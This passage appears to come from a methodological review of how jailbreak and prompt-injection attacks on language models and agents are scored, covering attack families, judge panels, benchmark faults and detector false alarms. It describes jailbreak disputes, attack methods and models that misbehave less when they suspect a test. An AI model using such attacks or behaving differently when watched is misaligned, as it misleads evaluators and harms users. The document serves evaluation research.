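Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack is more misleading if jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. This is hard to test by sending harmful requests to a model trained to refuse them, because a poor answer could result from either the refusal training or a lack of ability. Souly and colleagues separated the two by applying 37 jailbreaks to a model whose refusal training had been removed, and by adding the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. This could explain why phrase matching ranked jailbreaks so badly.

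*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives the loss a formula. If B is the accuracy of the original model before anyone trains or instructs it to refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak got an answer, then

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B.

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 25%, because the model has lost a quarter of its accuracy. The 60% figure leaves out refusals, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the jailbreak succeeds.

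The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, is much smaller for strong 2026 models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Even jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every set than the older Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the strongest jailbreak against Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

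Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals performed 40% worse on average, so the loss may still matter for longer tasks. The multiple-choice losses may be slightly understated, because Zhu and colleagues kept the best of ten ways of asking each set of questions, and an attacker who doesn't know the answers couldn't tell which way was best.

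Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks substantially reducing a model's ability when they argue that the model is safe. For the strongest models, a successful jailbreak is now likely to produce a correct answer, at least on questions like these. A developer who dismisses non-refusals as probably useless needs evidence from the specific model.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

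Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. Pliny posted screenshots and reported getting useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic also said some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

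The two sides disagreed partly about the facts and partly about what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic accepted that Pliny's method could get the model to continue after it had refused, but called this a familiar limitation of nearly all language models. This is a successful attack if the model only has to stop refusing, but not if its outputs have to give the attacker added capability, assuming Anthropic was right about what they contained. Checking that would take experts with access to the full outputs.

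A second dispute had larger consequences. Amazon researchers reported that they had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials that the researchers had used the model to get information for cyberattacks, according to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026). On June 12, the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

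The controls ended on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers' method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

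That comparison is good evidence that these outputs gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what the same method could have produced with more work, although Anthropic says the method exposed none of the model's unique abilities. The method did get past a safeguard. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block some probably harmless tasks as a safety margin, and it describes the reported behavior as a borderline case of such a task. The result counts as a failure if the test measures whether the classifiers blocked what they were meant to block, but not if it measures whether attackers gained capability.

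### Who sets a high bar

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up ratings for how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. A jailbreak that adds no capability gets a 0 regardless of its other ratings.

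There is a good argument for starting with capability gain, because security staff look for vulnerabilities every day to fix them, and a standard that counted all help with finding them as harm would make a useful model look dangerous. But the gain depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

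Under this bar, a model's defense success rate can rise with no change to the model because other companies' models have improved. If several developers' models share a weakness, each developer could point to the others' models and report that its own adds no capability.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object that developers usually grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often with unpublished rubrics, and have a commercial reason to understate the severity. Both have dealt with developers over jailbreak findings, so they have firsthand experience but are not neutral. They support Anthropic's scale as a start. They also want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule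 that expert, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

### Scores in place of a yes or no

*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) proposes replacing the single cutoff with a weighted ASR that accounts for the severity of each response, and applies it to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weighted rate uses more information than a cutoff, but someone still has to choose the weights, and one number can still hide the difference between systems A and B.

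Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, measure the probability of harm instead. One response shows only one of the many that a model could have given. For each prompt, they forced the model to begin with each of its 100 likeliest first tokens in turn, and sampled 100 continuations of each. If h(v) is the share of continuations judged harmful after opening v, and π(v) is the probability that the model picks that opening, then

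exposure = sum of π(v) × h(v) over all the openings.

This approximates the ASR that ordinary repeated sampling would give. They also report the plain average of h(v), which treats all 100 openings equally.

Suppose a model has 100 possible openings. It starts with the same harmless refusal 98% of the time, and the other 99 openings share the remaining 2%. If each of those 99 leads to harm 10% of the time, the exposure, which weights each opening by its probability, is 0.2%, while the plain average across openings is about 10%. If each leads to harm 90% of the time, the exposure is still only 1.8%, but the plain average is about 89%. A test with one response per prompt would probably find no harm in either case, although the model in the second case is far more vulnerable to an attacker who can influence how its answer begins.

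The method needs 10,000 responses per prompt. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities and control over its first token, which outside testers of commercial models often lack. An evaluator still has to set a threshold for harm, and a judge marks each response as meeting it or not. The result is a continuous measure of how likely the model is to meet that threshold, but it doesn't show how harmful the responses are.

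Evaluators should set that bar, including the exact cutoff, separately for each kind of harm before they test anything. If several judges score each response, the bar should also specify how many must agree. For an added-capability bar, evaluators should provide a dated list of the tools and models that count as already available, and experts who don't work for the developer should grade the responses. Evaluators should then publish how many responses received each score, broken down by attack and type of harm, so that readers can calculate the rate at a different cutoff. This doesn't require releasing any harmful text.

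## Deciding which cases enter the rate

Judges and success bars affect only the numerator of an attack success rate (ASR), but the denominator matters as much. Evaluators who agree on every verdict can still report very different rates if one of them leaves out failed runs, adds attacks that never work, or includes requests that aren't harmful.

### Pooling strong attacks with weak ones

For the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including harassment, cybercrime and child safety. An uncensored open model ran the attacks, which came from four families:

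- Tree search (TAP) tries several candidate prompts, scores the responses, and develops only the promising ones.
- Repeated rewriting (PAIR) revises a prompt after each refusal.
- Persuasion (PAP) rewords the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without using any feedback.
- Static templates (h4rm3l) apply six fixed disguises, such as an encoding or a role-play script.

During the attacks, a scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five models from different companies then judged each flagged response, and the attack counted as successful if at least four called the response harmful. Fable 5.1 was added to the study in a later round and tested against only two of the families. In this table, an attempt is one complete run of an attack on one request, however many prompts it sends.

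| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.8%) |
| Repeated rewriting | 333 of 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.7%) | not run |
| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.6%) |
| Static templates | 80 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |
| Everything pooled | 1,315 of 66,954 (2.0%) | 620 of 66,374 (0.9%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.2%) |
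| Tree search and persuasion only | 902 of 15,652 (5.8%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.7%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.2%) |

The study's text sometimes contradicts its tables. For example, the text describes persuasion as the most effective attack on Fable 5.1, but the tables show a higher rate for tree search.

Pooling all the attempts gives Opus 4.8 a defense success rate of 98%, but under tree search, its strongest attack, the rate was 91.5%. The static templates account for most of the difference. They made up 70% of the attempts and almost never worked, while the other three families together succeeded 6.2% of the time:

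pooled ASR = 0.70 × 0.17% + 0.30 × 6.2% ≈ 2.0%.

A tester could lower this figure further without changing the model. Six more templates that worked equally rarely would bring it down to 1.2%.

Pooling also distorts the comparison between models, because Fable 5.1 was never tested on the static templates. It looks about four times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 on the pooled figures, but only 1.4 times as vulnerable on the two families used to test all three models. Franco doesn't publish pooled rates and warns that the models' total counts aren't comparable, so a reader would have to pool the results to make this mistake.

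If attackers can choose which attack to use, the figure that matters is the share of requests that at least one attack broke. The published counts only put limits on that share. Tree search alone broke 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8, so the share is at least 8.5%, which is four times the pooled rate. It is at most 16.8%, which would require all 1,315 successes to fall on different requests.

The comparison on matched attacks also has a weakness, because a different model ran the attacks on Fable 5.1 than on the other two. Fable 5.1's higher rate might partly reflect a better attacker. Franco replies that a better attacker should have raised the success rates of both attack families about equally, whereas persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and tree search only 1.7 times as often. But the newer attacker may be better mainly at persuasion. Running it against Fable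 5 would settle the question, but nobody has done so.

### Changing how many judges must agree

Franco kept each judge's verdict, so the tables also show what the ASR would have been under other voting rules. These rates combine tree search and persuasion.

| Judges who must call the response harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
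| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 (the study's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

The defense success rate of Opus 4.8 ranges from 89.6% to 98.6% on the same responses, depending on how many of the five votes are needed to count an attack as successful. Opus 4.8 is the least safe of the three models if one or two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1 is the least safe if three or more are needed. When all five are needed, attacks succeed three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is the safest under every rule.

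Franco argues that any bias in the panel doesn't affect the gaps between models, because the same five judges assessed all three. The table doesn't support this, since raising the threshold from four votes to five cuts the rate for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 4.2 but the rate for Fable 5.1 by a factor of only 2.0.

The rows at either end depend heavily on a single model's labels. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled only 20% of the flagged responses harmful, while each of the other judges labeled between 58% and 67% harmful. The result under a unanimity rule therefore depends mostly on which responses Gemini labels harmful.

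The panel saw only responses that a scoring model had already flagged. The study's figures imply that the scorers flagged about 10.6% of the attempts on Opus 4.8 and 10.0% of those on Fable 5.1, almost the same as the rates when one vote is enough. The one-vote row therefore mostly reflects what the scorers flagged. For tree search, the Fable 5.1 round used a different scorer, so the reversed ranking in the top row may be due to that change.

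Harm that the scorers missed never reached the panel, so Franco describes all the rates as lower bounds. Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts against human labels on a large scale. In a small manual check of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the responses opened with something like a refusal and then supplied the harmful content.

### Counting silence as resistance

Many attempts in the AI4I study got an empty response, which the study counted as a failed attack. Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of the matched attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Leaving out the empty responses changes the results for tree search much more than those for persuasion.

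| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search disappears. The two rates for Fable 5 imply that it answered only about 52% of the tree-search attempts.

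The right denominator depends on why the model gave no response. If a safety filter blocked the exchange, and the same filter protects the product people use, the block is part of the defense and the 5.0% is fair. If the connection failed, the attempt provides no evidence about the model, and an attacker who tried again might get an answer. Franco treats a missing response as the model declining to engage, but the response rates alone can't establish that.

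The 9.7% instead measures how often Fable 5 does harm when it responds. That is useful to a developer who plans to make the model less evasive. However, each model's rate covers only the attempts that model answered, and these may differ in difficulty. If Fable 5 stayed silent on the most dangerous requests, the ones it answered were milder than those Opus 4.8 answered. A fairer comparison would use only requests that all the models answered.

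### Attacks that never reached the model

Tests of AI agents have a similar problem, because an agent may never open the file or message that contains the attack. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns ordinary tests of agents' skill into prompt-injection tests. The tool records an agent doing a task normally, picks a place where an outsider could have planted text, and searches for wording that misleads the agent. It then restarts the task with a defense in place, but the defended agent may take another route and never see the planted text.

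Wang and colleagues therefore calculate two rates. If S attacks succeed out of N, and the agent never reached the planted text in U cases, then

net ASR = S / N, and effective ASR = S / (N − U).

The choice of which cases to count matters most for systems that perform their tasks poorly, as the injection-trained model MetaSecAlign and the planning defense CaMeL did in these tests. AppWorld tests a personal assistant, VitaBench tests a customer-service agent, and Terminal-Bench tests an agent that types commands into a computer.

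| System and benchmark | Score on normal tasks | Net ASR | Effective ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, AppWorld | 82.5% | 24 of 48 (50.0%) | 24 of 41 (58.5%) |
| MetaSecAlign, AppWorld | 22.9% | 1 of 48 (2.1%) | 1 of 4 (25.0%) |
| MetaSecAlign, VitaBench | 13.6% | 10 of 85 (11.8%) | 10 of 28 (35.7%) |
| CaMeL, AppWorld | 33.7% | 0 of 48 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| CaMeL, Terminal-Bench | 0% | 0 of 45 (0%) | 0 of 0 (undefined) |

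MetaSecAlign's net rate on AppWorld implies a defense success rate of 98%, but the agent reached the planted text in only four runs. The effective rate isn't a good estimate either, since one successful attack in four is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 81%. The test mainly shows that this small model rarely got far enough into a task to be attacked. MetaSecAlign also runs on a different underlying model from the undefended agent, so the difference between their rates doesn't measure the defense's effect.

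CaMeL's zero attack success rate on Terminal-Bench is not evidence that it is secure, because the agent completed no tasks and encountered no attacks. On AppWorld, it reached the planted text 20 times, but in some cases the software may have given the model the original text instead of the altered version. Wang and colleagues warn that CaMeL's zeros do not prove it received and resisted every attack.

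A defense deserves credit for keeping an agent away from untrusted material, and only the net rate gives that credit. For an agent that does reach the material, the effective rate is closer to what a buyer needs to know, but it scores each defense on its own subset of the attacks.

Researchers must also decide how to count runs that crash or get no usable verdict. Wang and colleagues count them as failed attacks in both rates. On Terminal-Bench, 20 of 45 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, for a net ASR of 44%. Removing the seven attacks that the agent never reached raises this to 53%. The evaluators could score only 30 of the 45, and dividing by those gives 67%. If a defense makes the software crash more often, counting crashes as failed attacks raises the defense's apparent success rate.

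Refusals by the attacking model can have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues used a GPT model to write the attacks on AppWorld, only 29% succeeded, compared with at least 50% for three other attacking models. The GPT model often refused to write malicious text, and those refusals are not evidence that the target resisted an attack.

### Tasks that the benchmark itself breaks

A planted instruction can also ruin the agent's assigned task. In AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, some injections replace information the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill the user wants to pay. The agent can then ignore the attacker and still fail the task. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, also found scoring rules that were too strict. One task asks the agent to message a colleague and counts as done only if the colleague's inbox gains exactly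 one message, so an agent that sends the right message plus another one fails.

After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed the faulty tasks, the share that an undefended GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, while its ASR barely changed, from 34.2% to 34.3%. The faulty tasks had therefore made attacks look more disruptive than they were. They also hid differences between defenses, because even a perfect defense couldn't make an impossible task solvable.

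A fault in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, had a much larger effect on the attack success rate (ASR). In each test, the agent chooses which tools to use, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool. But the benchmark added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from a list that still included the attacker's tools, the ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

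This error makes an undefended model look less safe than it is, and it can also make a defense look more effective than it is. A product that only removed the tools the benchmark had added would appear to cut successful attacks by 87%, without making the model any better at resisting malicious text. A large reduction from a high starting rate is impressive only if real attackers could have achieved that starting rate.

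### Harmless requests on a harmful list

Some tests of harmful requests include items that aren't harmful, like the political prompts described earlier. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem elsewhere in that set of 160 prompts. Even without a jailbreak, the prompts counted as successful attacks 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%. The adult-content prompts included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without violating any reasonable reading of the policies.

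Harmless items usually raise the ASR, because models tend to answer them. If a share h of the list is harmless, the model answers all of those, and attacks succeed on a share a of the rest, the reported rate is

ASR = h + (1 − h)a.

With 30% harmless items and a true rate of 10%, the test reports 37%.

The error goes the other way for a defense that blocks too much. Suppose a list has 70 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones, and a filter blocks all 30 harmless requests but only 20 of the harmful ones. Because false alarms count as successful blocks, its reported defense success rate is 50%, although it stopped only 29% of the harmful requests.

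Prompt-injection tests also contain doubtful items. InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through tools, includes an example in which the user asks for the latest email about a project and the planted text is a request for traffic priority for an emergency vehicle. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that such a request can look legitimate without more context. Agent Security Bench counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, although some of those tools do nothing harmful.

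Evaluators should check the items against a written policy before they see any results. If they look for harmless items only among the requests a model answered, they will remove apparent attack successes but keep equally harmless items that the model refused. This lowers the attack success rate (ASR) even if every deletion is correct.

### Averages that hide the most exposed cases

Even if every case belongs in the rate, an average can hide the people or requests at greatest risk. Privacy researchers have studied this problem in detail for membership inference attacks, in which someone tries to tell whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on the files of patients with a certain disease, learning that a patient's file was included reveals their diagnosis.

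Researchers used to score membership inference attacks mainly by average accuracy. Suppose there are 10,000 training records and 10,000 others. One attack labels 6,000 of the training records and 4,000 of the others as members, so it is right 60% of the time. Another labels only 400 training records and ten others as members. It is right just 52% of the time because it misses most members, but about 98% of the records it labels as members were in the training data, compared with 60% for the first attack. The second attack is far more dangerous to the 400 people whose records it correctly identifies, despite its lower accuracy.

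*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in a real attack, which assumes that a model makes smaller errors on records it was trained on. Against an image classifier trained on half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack was 60% accurate on an equal mix of pictures from inside and outside the training data. Among the 1% of pictures it was most confident were in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It was much better at recognizing pictures that were not in the training data, which usually matters less for privacy.

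Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate, the share of members an attack correctly identifies, at a very low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, for example, the attack misclassifies at most one non-member in a thousand. By that measure, the 60%-accurate attack identified no members. An older attack with only 53.5% accuracy did better at low false positive rates than one with 59.5%.

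They also built a stronger attack, which trains many models, some with the target record and some without, to learn how large the error on that record usually is in each case. Then it checks which group the model under attack resembles more. At low false positive rates, it identified about ten times as many members as earlier attacks. A defense that had looked private under the older attacks might fail against this one.

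The recommended measure is still an average over all records, so it can miss the few that are most exposed. Aerni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, examined five privacy defenses without a mathematical guarantee. They found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage because those evaluations used weak attacks and did not measure how much the most vulnerable records leaked.

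Adding safe records lowers the average, just as adding static templates lowers a jailbreak rate. If an attack always identifies ten people out of 1,000 and never the rest, its true positive rate is 1%. Adding 9,000 people whom it can't identify lowers the rate to 0.1%, but the attack still identifies the original ten every time.

Measuring each record's risk is harder than measuring the average. It normally takes many trained models, because a single model gives only one result per record. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) reports that the usual curve, which combines scores from many records, doesn't give the correct false positive rate for any particular one. An overall false positive rate of 0.1% could mean 1% for a tenth of the records and zero for the others. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) proposes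 an estimate that needs less computation and ranks records by risk much as the attacks that train many models do. The estimate comes from a simplified statistical model, so it supports a ranking better than an exact probability for each person.

Jailbreak results can be just as uneven. In the AI4I study, attacks succeeded on 8.2% of the matched attempts against Fable 5.1, but on 45.6% of those involving psychological manipulation. The worst subcategory for Opus 4.8 was phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, and for Fable 5 it was misinformation, at 21.7%. The mix of requests also affects which model looks safer. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 on the full list, but on a list split evenly between cybersecurity and child safety, attacks would succeed about 3% of the time against Fable 5.1 and about 10% against Opus 4.8.

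The worst subcategory can also look bad by chance. The study has 55 subcategories, and the smallest contains only 28 requests, or 56 matched attempts. If every subcategory were that small and had a true rate of 8.2%, the worst would still typically show about 18%. The 45.6% is too high for chance to explain, but a small excess in one subcategory needs a retest on new requests.

### Tests that the model recognizes

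Alignment tests put a model in an invented situation to see whether it will, for example, deceive its user. Sometimes the model writes that it is probably being tested. If it behaves better in those cases, counting them lowers the measured rate of misbehavior without showing how the model would act in real use.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 scenarios and the model voices suspicion in 600 of them. It misbehaves in six of those (1%) and in 40 of the other 400 (10%). The overall rate is 4.6%, less than half the rate in the scenarios where the model voices no suspicion.

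If a system card reports only the 4.6% and the 60%, readers can't work out the misbehavior rate among the 400 cases without voiced suspicion. It could be anywhere from zero, if the model voiced suspicion in all 46 failures, to 11.5%, if it voiced suspicion in none of them. The card would have to report misbehavior separately for cases with and without voiced suspicion.

Dropping the cases where the model writes that it suspects a test, and publishing the 10%, only partly solves the problem. A model may suspect a test without writing it down, so the 10% could still be too low. The scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be more extreme than the rest, so the two groups could differ for reasons unrelated to suspicion. A better way to measure the effect of suspicion would be to rewrite the same scenarios to look more realistic and run both versions.

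## Counting false alarms and refusals of harmless requests

A system that refuses every request has a perfect defense success rate, so the rate means little without a measure of how much the defense hinders people who make legitimate requests.

Some published defenses come close to this extreme. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight prompt-injection defenses on 13 sets of tasks. Attention Tracker, a detector that looks for signs that a model's attention has shifted to a planted instruction, let through at most 1% of attacks on average. But with no attack present, it lowered the average score on users' tasks from 74% to 15%. The score was 3% or less on eight of the 13 sets.

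An attack success rate (ASR) can completely hide false alarms. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) defines the ASR as the share of malicious texts that a detector fails to flag. By that measure, Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M (10.0%) looks slightly better than a classifier from ProtectAI (11.2%). However, Meta's detector flagged 69% of harmless texts, compared with 7% for ProtectAI's.

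### When attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. On a test set that is half attacks, its precision is 99% and its F1 score is 0.97.

If only one real request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is 95/10,094, or 0.9%, so a reviewer will find about 105 false alarms for every real attack.

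With base rate π, recall R and false positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

| Share of requests that are attacks | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 49% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.16 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

The detector is the same in every row. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a similar drop in precision, from 0.893 when one prompt in ten is an attack to 0.070 when one in 1,000 is.

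### Raising F1 without improving the detector

Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) showed in *Anomaly Detection* how much the makeup of a test set can change F1. They used a standard method that learns only from normal data and flags whatever looks different. The method can't learn from anomalies in the training data, so some researchers move them into the test set rather than waste them. This makes the estimate more precise, but it also raises the share of anomalies in the test set.

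These results are for kddcup, a set of network-connection records, 19.7% of which count as anomalies. The second and fourth columns follow from that percentage.

| Test procedure | Anomalies in test set | F1 | F1 from flagging everything | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on a random 20% of the data | 20% | 0.102 | 0.33 | 0.736 |
| Add the training anomalies to the test set | 55% | 0.762 | 0.71 | 0.735 |
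| Also test on only 5% of the normal data | 83% | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.735 |
| Also pick the threshold with the best F1 on the test set | 83% | 0.971 | 0.91 | 0.737 |

F1 rose from 0.102 to 0.971, although the last column shows that the method was no better at ranking anomalies above normal cases. A detector that flags everything would get most of the final score.

The threshold changed along with the test set, so the share of anomalies doesn't explain the whole rise. But Fourure and colleagues proved that F1 rises with that share even when the threshold stays fixed. Recall depends only on the anomalies, so adding more of the same kind doesn't change it on average. Precision rises because the detector catches more anomalies for the same number of false alarms, and F1 rises with it because it combines precision and recall.

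They recommend the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the share of anomalies and is therefore better for comparing methods across test sets. But operators have to choose one threshold, and a high AUC doesn't mean that threshold works. Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on a benchmark of seven language tasks while flagging 89% of the harmless texts. On a second benchmark, made from exam questions, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 but missed 69% of attacks.

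### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

It is more useful to set each detector's threshold so that all of them flag the same small share of harmless inputs, then compare the share of attacks each one catches (its recall). Privacy researchers recommend the same measure for membership inference. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports recall at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% because most real prompts are harmless. Even a 1% rate is too high for some uses. In the example above, with 95% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% before half of the alarms were real.

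Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors in this way. To get harmless material of the kind an AI agent reads, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attack and no language model, and recorded the 339 outputs. Liu also used BIPIA, an older benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables and code. Four of the detectors were:

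| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged, default threshold | Tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false positives | BIPIA attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA, but its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It was nearly useless on AgentDojo. One harmless output that it flagged, with a score of 1.00, was just a notice that a password had been updated. Horizon-Labs was trained on agent-style inputs. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks, but the search could find only exact copies. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so the recall figures are upper limits.

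The "tasks stopped" column matters because one false alarm can end a whole task. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmless output, an agent that reads 50 of them has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so they usually stop fewer tasks than this calculation predicts. The AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each, so PIGuard's 29.5% false alarm rate would have stopped about 71% of them if its errors had been independent.

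Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used for scoring, which favors the detectors. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, on other data. *PVDetector* (2026) does this, choosing a threshold that flags at most 1% of 100 harmless queries and then testing on the rest. But 100 queries are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.7%.

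The test data also have to resemble what the detector will see in use. Jia and colleagues found that Attention Tracker flagged no harmless texts on either of their benchmarks, but in Geng and colleagues' tests it blocked most tasks. The two teams may have run it on different underlying models, but Geng and colleagues' own results also varied greatly with the type of text. With Attention Tracker in place, users' tasks scored 61% on one set of short questions and zero on two sets in which the model had to read retrieved documents.

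A pooled false positive rate can hide such differences. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a defense for a common standard that connects models to tools. The defense flagged 19.9% of harmless texts in their original form, but only 3.2% of those inside a wrapper. The overall rate was 11.7%, about what an even mix of the two would give. With nine wrapped texts for every original one, it would have been about 4.9%.

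Some tests use harmless inputs that look suspicious. Shire and Kim collected ordinary prompts on security topics from public sources. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its usual test data wrongly flagged about a third of them. The researchers trained three detectors and tried every threshold, but none reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of these prompts. Adding suspicious-looking harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written or selected to resemble attacks, but not on those from public sources. Shire and Kim caution that their test concentrates difficult cases and doesn't estimate the false alarm rate in normal use.

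The equivalent test for a chat model measures over-refusal. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, the benchmark pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe prompts that look similar. It therefore catches both models that refuse because of alarming words and models that answer everything. The lab lists the test as saturated, so a good score no longer helps much in comparing leading models.

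### Usefulness with and without an attack

Some defenses change the model instead of blocking inputs. Their side effects are harder to see because the model still answers but may answer worse.

Jia and colleagues re-tested two of these, StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore planted instructions. The developers had checked usefulness by asking a judge model to compare answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The defended and undefended models beat the older model about equally often. That comparison can hide damage from the training, because two unequal models can score alike against a weak one. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended one, StruQ's answers won only 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%, whereas equally good models would each win about half.

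They then scored all three models on tasks with known answers and attacked them with GCG, the string-search attack. The attack scores measure how well each model performed the attacker's task.

| | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task, seven language tasks | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| User's task, exam questions | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Attacker's task under GCG, seven language tasks | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
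| Attacker's task under GCG, exam questions | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
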